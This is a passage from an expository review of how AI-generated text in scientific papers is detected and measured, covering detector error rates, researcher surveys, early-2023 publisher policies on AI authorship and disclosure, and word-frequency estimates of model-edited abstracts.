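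Rosati and the organisers both concluded that publishers should not yet rely on such detectors. Kashnitsky and colleagues warned that each new model, "say, GPT-4", would be a new challenge. *Papilusion at DAGPap24* (2024) describes a later competition in which teams had to label each word in documents that mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT and other tools.

Formatting can also reveal which texts were generated. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific text used to test detectors. In several, the human texts had kept the line breaks of the original PDF, while the generated texts were single blocks. On three of the collections, a simple program using 27 superficial features outperformed every detector tested. Moving only the line breaks in generated abstracts reversed 20% to 27% of one detector's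 correct decisions.

### When few papers are AI-written

On its challenge set, OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. What a flag means also depends on how common AI-written papers are. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers and AI wrote 2% of them:

- Of the 200 AI-written papers, the classifier flags 26%, or 52.
- Of the 9,800 human-written papers, it flags 9%, or 882.
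- Of the 934 flagged papers, 52 are AI-written, or about 6%.

An editor who rejected every flagged paper would turn away 882 human-written papers and 52 generated ones, and would miss another 148 generated papers. A paper without a flag would have a 1.6% chance of being AI-written, only slightly below the 2% rate among all submissions.

The same calculation for the results of Gao's test shows how much the answer depends on the share of AI-written papers.

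| Reader or detector | AI text caught | Human text flagged | Flags that are right if 2% of papers are AI-written | If 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | 26% | 9% | 6% | 42% |
| Gao's readers | 68% | 14% | 9% | 55% |
| GPT-2 Output Detector on Gao's abstracts | 86% | 6% | 23% | 78% |

When generated papers are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more AI text does. If 2% of papers had been AI-written and OpenAI's classifier had caught them all but still flagged 9% of human-written papers, only 18% of its flags would have been correct. If it had still caught 26% of the AI-written papers but flagged only 0.1% of the human-written ones, 84% would have been correct. OpenAI's figures came from deliberately difficult texts, so the classifier may have done better on ordinary papers. Even so, OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because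 of its low accuracy.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors now flag very little human-written academic text. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts, including research abstracts, and 200 generated ones. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and the detector flagged one.

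Pangram missed many generated abstracts, however. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models reduce abstracts to key points and then expand these into new text. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human-written, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. If Muse-Glimmer had rewritten 2% of abstracts, about 95% of Pangram's flags would still be correct, because it rarely flags human-written ones. A flag from a detector like this is much stronger evidence than one from OpenAI's classifier, but the absence of a flag may be only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

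Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, which failed abruptly when a new generation of models used different vocabulary. A detector trained on OpenAI's models up to GPT-5's release caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a detector tuned to current models may miss text from 2022 or 2023. The GPT-2 Output Detector, which had done well on Gao's abstracts, missed more than two-thirds of each model version's rewrites.

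Detectors also have trouble distinguishing text that a model edited from text that it drafted. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Google model either improve the prose of a published abstract or write a new one from the article. The table gives their results for papers from 2013 to 2015.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
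|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Prose improved by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84% |

A flag on an AI-improved abstract correctly indicates that AI changed the wording, but an editor would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the author didn't do the work. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. An author who openly used AI to polish an abstract was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who generated an abstract with AI and disguised it.

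Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, disagreed on 118 of 1,000 news articles sampled in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). In 108 of those, only Pangram detected AI.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a document and a plain instruction to judge who wrote it. On about 36,000 documents, including peer reviews and academic writing, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram's latest version. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One co-author works at Pangram. GPT-4o, from 2024, had been little better than guessing.

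Claude Fable 5.2 also had to judge whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas, which matters more to an editor than who chose the words. It was right about the ideas 97% of the time on a sample of 860 documents. But when a person had written a text and an AI had reworded or polished it, the model detected the AI's part in the prose only 81% of the time. It also correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the anonymous reviews it was given from a 2020 machine learning conference, so an editor who used such a model to look for AI text could also learn who wrote a confidential review.

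## What researchers said about their own use

Polls, interviews and disclosure statements rely on researchers' own accounts of how they used GPT models. These accounts can cover uses that leave no trace in a published text, such as looking for ideas or choosing papers to read. But the results depend on who answers, how respondents understand the question and what they might lose by admitting use.

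### Before ChatGPT

An early survey went to researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. The organisers wanted to know which tools to build for the field. They opened the survey on 22 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and published the results in December. It had 15 questions and received 22 responses.

They asked how much time respondents had spent generating text with GPT models, because they suspected that most researchers underrated GPT-3, often after very little practice with it. Neither GPT-3 nor Elicit appears in the list of tools that respondents used to organise their notes, research and writing. Eleven mentioned Google Docs, six pen and paper, and five Roam, a note-taking program. The question gave programs like these as examples, so someone who used GPT-3 only for brainstorming might not have thought to list it.

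Respondents complained that there were too many papers to read, that relevant ones were hard to find and that writing was slow. They mostly discussed language models as something that might help later. One thought GPT-3 could already pick out clearly bad research proposals. Another feared that making writing easier would produce more "undigested thoughts" and make good work harder to find.

The organisers also asked respondents to rate hypothetical tools, assuming the tools worked. Many strongly agreed that they would be more productive if an AI version of their favourite researcher commented on their drafts. They were less interested in a copy of their discussion forum where GPT wrote the posts. These answers don't show how respondents used existing tools.

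The organisers gave the clearest report of use. One of them used GPT-3 to list the key points in the open-ended answers, so the published themes may partly reflect what GPT-3 picked out.

A sample of 22 is too small to show that a tool was rare. Even if it had been random and no respondent had used Elicit, up to about 13% of the field could have been using it (a one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Researchers interviewed for *Nature*'s *Could AI help you to write your next paper?* in November 2022 described their own use in more detail. Einarsson asked GPT-3 for comments on his abstracts, Chan and Nilsonne searched for papers with Elicit, and others used writing tools built on other companies' models. Journalists writing about such tools look for people who use them, so the interviews don't show how common use was. They do suggest that early users preferred tasks where they could easily judge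 the output, for example by deciding whether to follow a suggestion or open a paper.

### *Nature*'s reader poll

In February 2023, *Nature* reported a poll of 672 readers who had chosen to respond. About 80% had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool, and 8% used one every day. About 16% used such tools for manuscripts and about 16% for literature reviews. Because of a technical error, the figures for individual tasks are based on about 500 responses, so each 16% represents about 80 people.

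The 80% figure is a poor measure of academic use because it includes anyone who had typed a single question into ChatGPT, which was free and less than three months old. The 16% who used a tool for manuscripts are more relevant, but could include both people who had corrected one sentence and people who had generated a whole draft.

Readers who had tried ChatGPT were probably more likely to answer a poll about it. A larger poll of the same kind would have had the same bias.

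### Surveys from later in 2023

*Nature* also surveyed 3,838 postdoctoral researchers in 2023. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* reports that 31% used generative AI, most often to refine text (63%). If the 63% is a share of those users, about 20% of all respondents refined text with AI. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Scholarly Writing* reports that in another 2023 survey, of more than 1,600 scientists, 30% used generative AI to help prepare manuscripts.

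The best-documented survey of that year is by Ng, Maduranayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes and perceptions of medical researchers towards the use of artificial intelligence*. They sent 61,560 invitations to corresponding authors listed on recent medical journal articles. The survey was open from 9 July to 11 August 2023. They received 2,452 responses (4.0%), and 2,165 eligible people finished the survey. Students could not take part, and 73% of respondents had published more than 20 articles.

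Of 2,125 respondents, 1,107 (52%) said they had used a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, for a purpose related to research. The preprint also reports that 1,180 (56%) had never done so. The two groups add up to 162 more people than answered the question, so some respondents must be in both. Subtracting the 1,180 from the total leaves 945 users (44%), which is closer to the roughly 895 people who answered the follow-up questions on how often they used chatbots for each task.

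Of the 896 people who answered the follow-up question about writing and editing manuscripts, 370 used a chatbot "sometimes" or "rarely". This is 41% of those who answered, but only 17% of everyone who finished the survey. Neither figure includes people who used one "often" or "always". 65% thought chatbots would be helpful for manuscripts, so many more people approved of this use than reported it.

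Smaller surveys reached quite different people. *Knowledge, Perceptions and Attitude of Researchers Towards Using ChatGPT in Research* invited 512 researchers between June and August 2023, and 200 completed the questionnaire. Their median age was 35, and 36% had not published anything, which matters because a question about using ChatGPT for one's papers means little to someone who has never written one.

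### Why the percentages do not form a trend

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* readers, February 2023 | 672 | Ever tried ChatGPT or a similar tool | 80% |
| *Nature* readers, February 2023 | about 500 | Used such tools for manuscripts | 16% |
| Ng and colleagues, July to August 2023 | 2,125 | Used a chatbot for research purposes | 52% |
| Postdocs, 2023 | 3,838 | Used generative AI | 31% |
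| Scientists, 2023 | over 1,600 | Used generative AI to help prepare manuscripts | 30% |

The broadest figures from the surveys drop from 80% to 31% within a year. The difference must come from the questions and the respondents rather than from a fall in use, because people who have tried a tool cannot later become people who have never tried it.

The two manuscript figures, 16% and later 30%, cannot be used to measure how much use increased. The first comes from readers who chose to answer a poll and the second from a different sample, and the wording of the questions may also have affected the results. An increase is still plausible, because researchers had had more time to try ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime.

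Differences in who responds can have a very large effect. If a share p of researchers use chatbots, and users are k times as likely to respond as non-users, the survey will find a share of

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives p = q / (q + k(1 − q)). The table applies this to three of the results.

| Share found by the survey | True share if users were twice as likely to respond | True share if users were five times as likely |
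|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 44% |
| 52% | 35% | 18% |
| 31% | 18% | 8% |

Nobody knows k for any of these surveys, and it could differ between them. It could be below 1 if heavy users were too busy to respond or did not want to admit their use. About 96% of those invited to Ng's survey did not respond, so without assumptions about them, the share of users among everyone invited could be from 2% to 98%.

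To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question several times. Comparisons within one survey are safer, because the same people answered both questions. In *Nature*'s poll, for example, many more respondents said they had tried a chatbot than said they had used one for a manuscript.

### The rules of early 2023

The 2023 call for papers of ICML, a machine learning conference, prohibited text generated by a language model such as ChatGPT, except as part of a paper's experiments. A doctoral candidate at the University of Toronto, quoted in VentureBeat's *That's so meta ML conference debates use of ChatGPT in papers*, objected to a "blanket ban" and wrote, "I use it as a non-native English speaker".

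The organisers responded in ICML's *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that the rule covered only text produced entirely by a model, not the polishing of authors' own writing. They were worried about plagiarism and who owns generated text, and said that less than two months with ChatGPT had not been enough to settle these questions. They planned no automated checks and would investigate a paper only if somebody raised a significant concern.

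ACL, a conference on language processing, took a different approach. It added a question about writing assistants to a checklist that all authors had to complete, and published the answers with accepted papers. The organisers distinguished several kinds of help:

- **Language only.** Authors did not need to disclose paraphrasing or polishing of their own text.
- **Literature search.** Authors could use a model to find papers but had to read the papers themselves.
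- **Descriptions of well-known concepts.** Authors had to specify where they had used generated text and convince reviewers that they had checked it.
- **New ideas.** Authors should acknowledge the model and look for an earlier human source.
- **New ideas and new text together.** The organisers discouraged this, because a person who contributed both would be a co-author, and a model could not be one.

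Editors' associations concentrated on authorship and disclosure. Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, set out the advice of the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME). They said chatbots could not be authors, in part because they cannot hold copyright or sign a conflict-of-interest statement. They wanted authors to report the name, version and source of any chatbot they used, and how they had prompted it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also ruled out AI authors and asked for disclosure in the methods section. *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023) dates COPE's statement to 13 February.

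The journal *Science* had the strictest policy. *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023) reported that its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, ruled out text, figures and images made by AI tools and warned that breaking the rule could count as scientific misconduct. Springer Nature allowed authors to use such tools if they documented this in the methods or acknowledgements. Sankaran's article reverses Springer Nature's authorship rule by omitting the word "not". Under Nature's policy, language models do not satisfy its authorship criteria. Elsevier let authors use AI to improve readability and language, but not to replace tasks such as interpreting data.

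| Organisation | Date in 2023 | Can AI be an author? | Can a paper contain AI-written text? | Must authors disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | January | Not addressed | No, but AI may edit the authors' text | Not addressed |
| ACL | January | No | Yes, with checks and limits | Yes, except for language help |
| WAME | 20 January | No | Yes | Yes, including prompts |
| Springer Nature | 24 January | No | Yes | Yes |
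| *Science* | by 27 January | No | No | No provision for allowed text |
| *Jinan Journal* | 10 February | No | Yes | Yes, with proof of originality |
| COPE | 13 February | No | Yes | Yes |

The *Jinan Journal*, a Chinese journal of philosophy and social science, announced that it would reject papers that listed a language model as a co-author (Asia News Network, *Chinese academic journal bans listing AI chatbot as co-author*, 2023). The preprint server arXiv took the same view of authorship on 31 January (UKSG, 2023). The Council of Science Editors later gave similar advice and also asked for disclosure.

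The organisations therefore agreed on authorship, the issue that affected the fewest papers. In March 2023, The Scholarly Kitchen criticised major publishers for focusing on authorship and neglecting the many other uses of GPT, such as searching the literature, summarising articles and discussing results. Authors also got little guidance from their employers. In Ng and colleagues' survey that summer, only 10% of respondents said their institution had a policy on chatbots in research.

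### What authors had reason to admit

Venues' rules gave authors different reasons to disclose their use or keep quiet about it. Suppose that in February 2023 an author had ChatGPT draft a paragraph of background. At a Springer Nature journal, the author could mention this in the methods section with little risk. At *Science*, the same statement would have been an admission of possible misconduct, and at ICML, evidence of breaking the rules. An author who had already used generated text could avoid trouble at either venue by not mentioning it, and ICML had announced that it would not run checks.

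ACL did not require authors to disclose tools they used only to polish a paragraph. *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024) notes that the publisher Wiley also excluded tools for spelling, grammar and general editing from its guidelines. WAME, however, advised anyone who used a chatbot to help write a paper to declare it.

These exemptions could leave many users out of disclosure counts, because refining text was the main use that postdocs reported. If 100 authors use ChatGPT, 60 of them only for polishing, and a journal exempts polishing, only 40 have to disclose their use.

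Some authors seem to apply such an exemption on their own. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines checklists from EMNLP 2025, another conference on language processing. One paper's authors answered no when asked whether they had included information about their use of AI assistants, and explained that they had used tools such as Grammarly only for small grammatical corrections. A program that counted only the yes and no answers would miss this disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) used a language model to read these checklists and record whether the authors described their use on the form, pointed to a section of the paper or gave no information.

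*Perceptions and Detection of AI Use in Manuscript Preparation for Academic Journals* (2023) surveyed academics in August and September 2023 about what they thought they ought to report. The survey asked about ChatGPT first, and then about Word, Grammarly, proofreaders and research assistants. The paper warns that respondents might try to give consistent answers, which would make their attitudes to ChatGPT and to older kinds of help look more alike than they were.

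*Science* dropped its ban in November 2023 and allowed AI-written text and figures if authors acknowledged and explained the use, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors then had less reason to hide their use, so any later increase in disclosures could partly reflect greater openness rather than greater use.

### Acknowledgements and credits

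*Patterns and Purposes* (2025) is the most detailed count of disclosure statements, but it extends well beyond the first months of ChatGPT. It analyses 135 authors' declarations of AI use. In 99 of them (73%), the main tool was ChatGPT or a related one. The most common purpose was to improve readability (58%), but some authors mentioned statistical analysis, generating content, brainstorming or literature searches. About a fifth had used two tools.

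Most authors who named ChatGPT did not give the version, although WAME had asked for it. From March 2023 onwards, "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the declarations are much less useful as evidence about particular models. The percentages cover only authors who chose to disclose their use. If many authors thought that polishing needed no declaration, the share of all users who wanted to improve readability would be higher than 58%.

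Khalifa and Ibrahim (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT involvement in scientific and medical writing*, searched PubMed for articles from 1 January to 29 November 2023 and selected 41 about AI in scientific writing. Researchers had used AI in some part of the work for 31 of these articles, and they mentioned it in the acknowledgements of 19.

The other 12 teams did not necessarily hide their use. At least seven of their papers tested ChatGPT's writing. In one, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write abstracts for readers to identify. They described the prompts in their methods, which disclosed the use without an acknowledgement. People who write about ChatGPT are unusually likely to mention that they used it, so the share of 19 in 31 cannot be applied to authors in general.

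None of the 41 articles listed AI as an author, but other works did. *Generative AI in Writing Research Papers* (2023) reports 104 scholarly works that credited ChatGPT or a similar tool as an author by November 2023. Stokel-Walker had found at least four in January. These counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the two searches used different methods and four was a minimum. But they show that authors still found outlets for such credits after the large publishers had ruled them out.

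A count of papers also doesn't measure how many researchers used these models. MDedge relays a report that the radiologist Som Biswas used ChatGPT to write 16 articles in four months, and that four journals had published five of them. If that is accurate, one frequent user could account for as many papers as a dozen occasional users.

### How much of the literature was opinion

Articles about ChatGPT appeared much faster than studies of what researchers did with it. According to Khalifa and Ibrahim, Levin and colleagues searched PubMed for "ChatGPT" on 15 February 2023 and found 42 articles, 52% of them editorials. When Khalifa and Ibrahim repeated the search about ten months later, they got 1,809 results.

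Sallam (2023), in *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, reviewed the early literature in more detail. A search of PubMed and Google Scholar that ended on 16 February 2023 found 280 records, and Sallam kept 60 after removing duplicates and irrelevant or inaccessible texts. Of these, 20 were preprints, 19 were editorials or letters to editors, and the other 21 ranged from research articles to commentaries, news and opinion pieces. A preprint may or may not contain new data, so it is unclear how many of the 60 records did.

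Sallam counted how many records mentioned each benefit or risk:

| Benefit or risk | Records (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Any concern | 58 |
| Any benefit | 51 |
| Ethical concerns, such as bias and plagiarism | 33 |
| Benefits for academic writing | 31 |
| Incorrect information | 20 |
| Wrong or inadequate references | 10 |

These counts of what people wrote about ChatGPT give a prediction in a letter the same weight as a measured result. Only 10 of the 60 records mentioned problems with references, although the authors who checked ChatGPT's references in early 2023 found many of them invented. Fabricated references were not necessarily rare, since many of the writers may never have asked for references or checked them.

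By November the mix had changed somewhat, at least in Khalifa and Ibrahim's sample. Editorials were still the most common type of article, but they made up only 15 of the 41 (37%). Editorials, letters, correspondence, commentaries and similar pieces together made up at least 24 (59%). The sample depends heavily on the search terms. An article qualified if it contained "scientific writing", or "medical writing" together with a term for AI, so the search would have missed a study that referred only to "academic writing" or "manuscript preparation".

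The labels are also an imperfect guide to content. Khalifa and Ibrahim list Alkaissi and McFarlane's test of ChatGPT on bone disease and Macdonald's simulated vaccine study as editorials, though both report prompts, output and errors. Some original research in the sample has no data on how ChatGPT writes. Levin's article, for example, counts publications about ChatGPT. The share of editorials is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the literature was opinion, but it does explain why so many articles contain so few observations of ordinary use.

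### Surveys since 2023

Later surveys have reached more people, but their questions still differ. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Scholarly Writing* reports a 2024 survey of about 3,000 researchers and health care professionals, 54% of whom had used AI. This is close to the 52% in Ng's survey a year earlier, but the 54% includes people who did no research and uses unrelated to papers.

In *Nature*'s 2025 survey of some 5,000 researchers, about 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper, and about 8% to write a first draft. The first figure is slightly below the 30% who had reported using it to help prepare manuscripts in 2023. Use is unlikely to have fallen in those two years, which is another reason not to compare surveys with different wording and samples.

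Chatbot use was also less common for peer review than for general purposes. *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots* reports a survey on peer review in medical journals, with about 1,060 respondents. Although 88% had used ChatGPT for some purpose, 70% had never used any chatbot for peer review.

More researchers say they would use a model for reviewing if the rules allowed it. When ICML's organisers surveyed their community before adopting two parallel policies, about 70% of respondents said they were likely or very likely to use a language model to polish reviews they had written. About 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

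People also admit more when their answers cannot be traced to them. More than a fifth of the reviewers under ICML's 2026 ban admitted in the anonymous survey that they had broken it.

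## Traces of use in published papers

Published text contains evidence of model use that doesn't depend on authors admitting it. Checking papers one at a time with a detector produces too many false positives when generated text is rare, so most researchers estimate how common it is across thousands of papers, without identifying which ones contain it. These estimates show a very large increase from 2024 onwards. They show a much smaller one in the years before GPT-4, partly because few authors used the models and partly because the methods are too coarse to detect so little use.

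### Tortured phrases

The first traces that researchers linked to GPT models probably came from other software. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described some computer science papers with bizarre phrases in place of standard technical terms. They found the first examples by chance and used those to search for more.

| Phrase in the paper | Usual term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
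| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| irregular timberland | random forest |
| flag to clamor | signal to noise |
| haze figuring | cloud computing |

In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large database of academic papers, for 30 such phrases. The journal with the most matches was Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. One paper, on heart valve surgery, reproduced the circuit diagram of a water leak detector.

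Cabanac and colleagues suspected that language models had produced some of this text. They ran the GPT-2 Output Detector on the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, and on several other sets for comparison. Gao's team later tried the same detector on abstracts written by ChatGPT.

| Abstracts | Number | Score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, fast acceptance, 2021 | 389 | 81% |
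| The same journal, earlier and slower acceptance | 50 | 16% |
| Applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| A Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| Elsevier journals in all fields, 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

In the large Elsevier sample, 72% of the abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems* scored at least 0.7. Among the other journals with 25 or more abstracts above that score, the highest share was 13.6%.

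The journal clearly had a problem, but the translated abstracts show that a high score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT was used. The 3% of ordinary Elsevier abstracts that scored high amounts to about 4,200 papers. Most were probably false alarms or translations, since access to GPT-3 still required an application at the time.

Paraphrasing software is a better explanation for the tortured phrases than GPT. Spinbot, a free website that swaps words for synonyms, reproduced them when Cabanac and colleagues gave it the correct terms. The Internet Archive has a copy of the site from January 2011, seven years before the first GPT. One paper also expanded CNN, short for convolutional neural network, as "Cable News Network", an error typical of a program that replaces terms without regard to context. A GPT model writes probable words, and "counterfeit consciousness" is a very improbable term for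 artificial intelligence. Wahle's readers could hardly tell GPT-3's much smoother paraphrases from human writing.

The detector results fit this explanation too. Two published abstracts scored 0.02% and 0.22%, and their garbled versions in a suspect paper scored 59% and 97%. Cabanac and colleagues did not run a whole set of abstracts through Spinbot and then through the detector, which would have tested the idea directly. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) attributes the phrases to paraphrasing tools that authors use to escape plagiarism checks. A program called the Problematic Paper Screener now searches the literature for these phrases, and a person checks each match.

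Some of the suspect papers also cited works that Cabanac and colleagues could not find. One of these was titled "Utilizing a counterfeit neural organization", so someone had probably run a real reference list through the same software. An untraceable reference in a paper from 2021 is therefore weak evidence that its authors used GPT-3.

ChatGPT left more direct traces when authors pasted its replies without reading them closely. Some papers from 2023 contain the phrase "As an AI language model" or "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. Such a phrase is nearly conclusive evidence that ChatGPT was used for that paper. But Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, puts the number of known cases at a few dozen among several million papers a year. Authors who proofread would have removed the phrase.

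### Counting excess words

Authors are less likely to remove ordinary words that a model happens to overuse. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which subtracted the expected number of deaths from the actual number. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word. The expected share for 2024 was

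q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

where p is the share in the year shown. The formula extends any increase between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula holds its share constant, which makes a false excess less likely. It skips 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected that year's abstracts.

In 2024, the share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above the expected share. If nothing else had made the word more popular, models must have changed at least 5.2% of abstracts. This is a lower bound because it excludes abstracts that a model edited without adding "potential", and edited abstracts that would have contained the word anyway.

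Counting abstracts that contain any of several marker words raises the lower bound. Kobak and colleagues tried a set of ten common words, including "additionally", "crucial" and "insights", and a set of 291 rarer ones. The sets shared no words but gave almost the same result, 13.4% and 13.6%. Their final estimate is that models changed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), covered data only up to June and gave 11%.

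The true share may be several times the lower bound. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the equation

q = (1 − β)h + βm

q is now the observed share of texts with a marker word, h is the share expected in human writing, m is the share in model-edited texts, and β is the proportion of texts that a model has edited. Solving for β gives (q − h) / (m − h). Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h) / (1 − h).

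For the word "these" in biomedical abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and h was 0.33. The simple gap is 17 points, and the improved bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every edited text contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore pick the set of words that gives the highest bound and treat that bound as an estimate, which was 68% for the same abstracts.

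They tested the procedure on simulated texts in which human word use stayed the same over time, and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. The test shows that the calculation works if h is right, but it does not show that a trend from 2018–2022 correctly predicts how people would have written in 2025.

### Estimating a blend of human and model text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, use samples of generated text instead of extending a trend. They treat each month's papers as a blend of human and model writing and look for the proportions that fit best:

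1. They take papers from 2020 as examples of human writing.
2. They have a language model reduce paragraphs from older papers to outlines, then write new paragraphs from the outlines. This keeps the content roughly the same and resembles what an author does when expanding notes with ChatGPT.
3. For each word, they count how often it occurs in human sentences and in generated ones.
4. For each month, they find the share α that makes the published sentences most probable, by maximising Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

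In the formula, xᵢ is a sentence, P(xᵢ) is its probability according to word counts from human text, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability according to those from generated text. Suppose the estimate used only one word, which occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of generated ones. If the word occurs in 1.4% of a given month's sentences, the best fit is α = (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 10%. Liang and colleagues use the full vocabulary, which makes the estimate much more stable.

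The result is a share of sentences, so it isn't directly comparable with Kobak's share of abstracts. It also covers only substantial rewriting. When Liang and colleagues had a model proofread 1,000 abstracts in each of several fields, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point. So the method would miss most authors who used ChatGPT just to correct their English.

To check the method, the team took 3,000 papers from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and mixed in generated text in known proportions from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true proportion. This is a fairly demanding test, because the papers were at least a year newer than those used to fit the method. But the team generated the added text itself, and real authors may prompt a model quite differently. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this type,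 both on computer science abstracts from early 2024, gave estimates of 18% and 35%.

### The baseline before ChatGPT

The table gives Liang and colleagues' estimates for the month before ChatGPT's release, with 95% confidence intervals, and for the last month they studied.

| Abstracts | November 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science preprints | 2.4% (2.1% to 2.7%) | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering preprints | 2.9% (2.3% to 3.5%) | 18.0% |
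| Mathematics preprints | 2.5% (2.1% to 2.9%) | 7.7% |
| *Nature* and 14 related journals | 3.4% (2.8% to 4.0%) | 8.9% |

The method gives similar figures for text known to be human, so the first column is not evidence of GPT-3 use. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates low shares. The order of the fields also doesn't fit GPT-3 use. Its known early users were mostly computer scientists, but computer science has the lowest estimate of the four and the *Nature* journals have the highest.

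Kobak and colleagues' method gives no sign of model use in these years either. They repeated their search for excess words for every year from 2013. The pandemic years had many, up to 190 in 2021, but almost all were content words, such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". In 2024, nearly all the excess words were style words, such as "delves", which appeared 28 times as often as expected.

Neither result rules out a small number of users. Suppose 300 researchers each had GPT-3 rewrite two abstracts in 2022 and posted both papers on the preprint server arXiv. Liang and colleagues' collection has about 181,000 arXiv papers a year, so these 600 would be 0.3% of a year's total. They would raise an estimate of 2.4% to 2.7%, which is still inside the confidence interval for computer science. The increase would be larger if all 600 papers were in computer science, but still well below the method's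 possible error of 3.5 percentage points.

The same 600 abstracts would be only 0.04% of the roughly 1.5 million papers that PubMed adds each year. To count as an excess word, a common word has to exceed its expected share by one percentage point, or about 15,000 abstracts. Sixty extra uses would be easier to notice for a rare word that usually appears 100 times than for one that appears 100,000 times, but a tenth of the rewritten abstracts would have to gain the same rare word.

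GPT-3 may not have favoured the same words as later models. Kobak and colleagues chose their marker words from papers published in 2024, and Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors showed how much vocabulary can change between generations of models. The trend-based methods also treat papers from 2021 and 2022 as human writing, so they would count any increase in a word's frequency that GPT-3 caused in those years as part of the normal trend.

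### Publication delay and the first months of 2023

The study period ended fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release, and many journals take longer than that to accept a paper. *Microprocessors and Microsystems* used to take 161 days, and at that pace a manuscript submitted on the release date, 30 November 2022, would have been accepted on 10 May 2023. Most journal papers published by mid-March 2023 must therefore have been largely complete before ChatGPT was released, though authors could have used it for late revisions. Text that authors drafted with ChatGPT in February 2023 could appear in journals at any time that year, alongside text from GPT-4.

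The highest early estimate of ChatGPT use, 10%, is probably too high. It comes from a study by Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, that ran several detectors on journal abstracts from December 2022 to February 2023. Few researchers could have used ChatGPT to write those abstracts, so false alarms probably account for most of the 10%. Holzwarth and colleagues left another detector, Sapling, out of their comparison because it gave high estimates of use for papers from before 2022.

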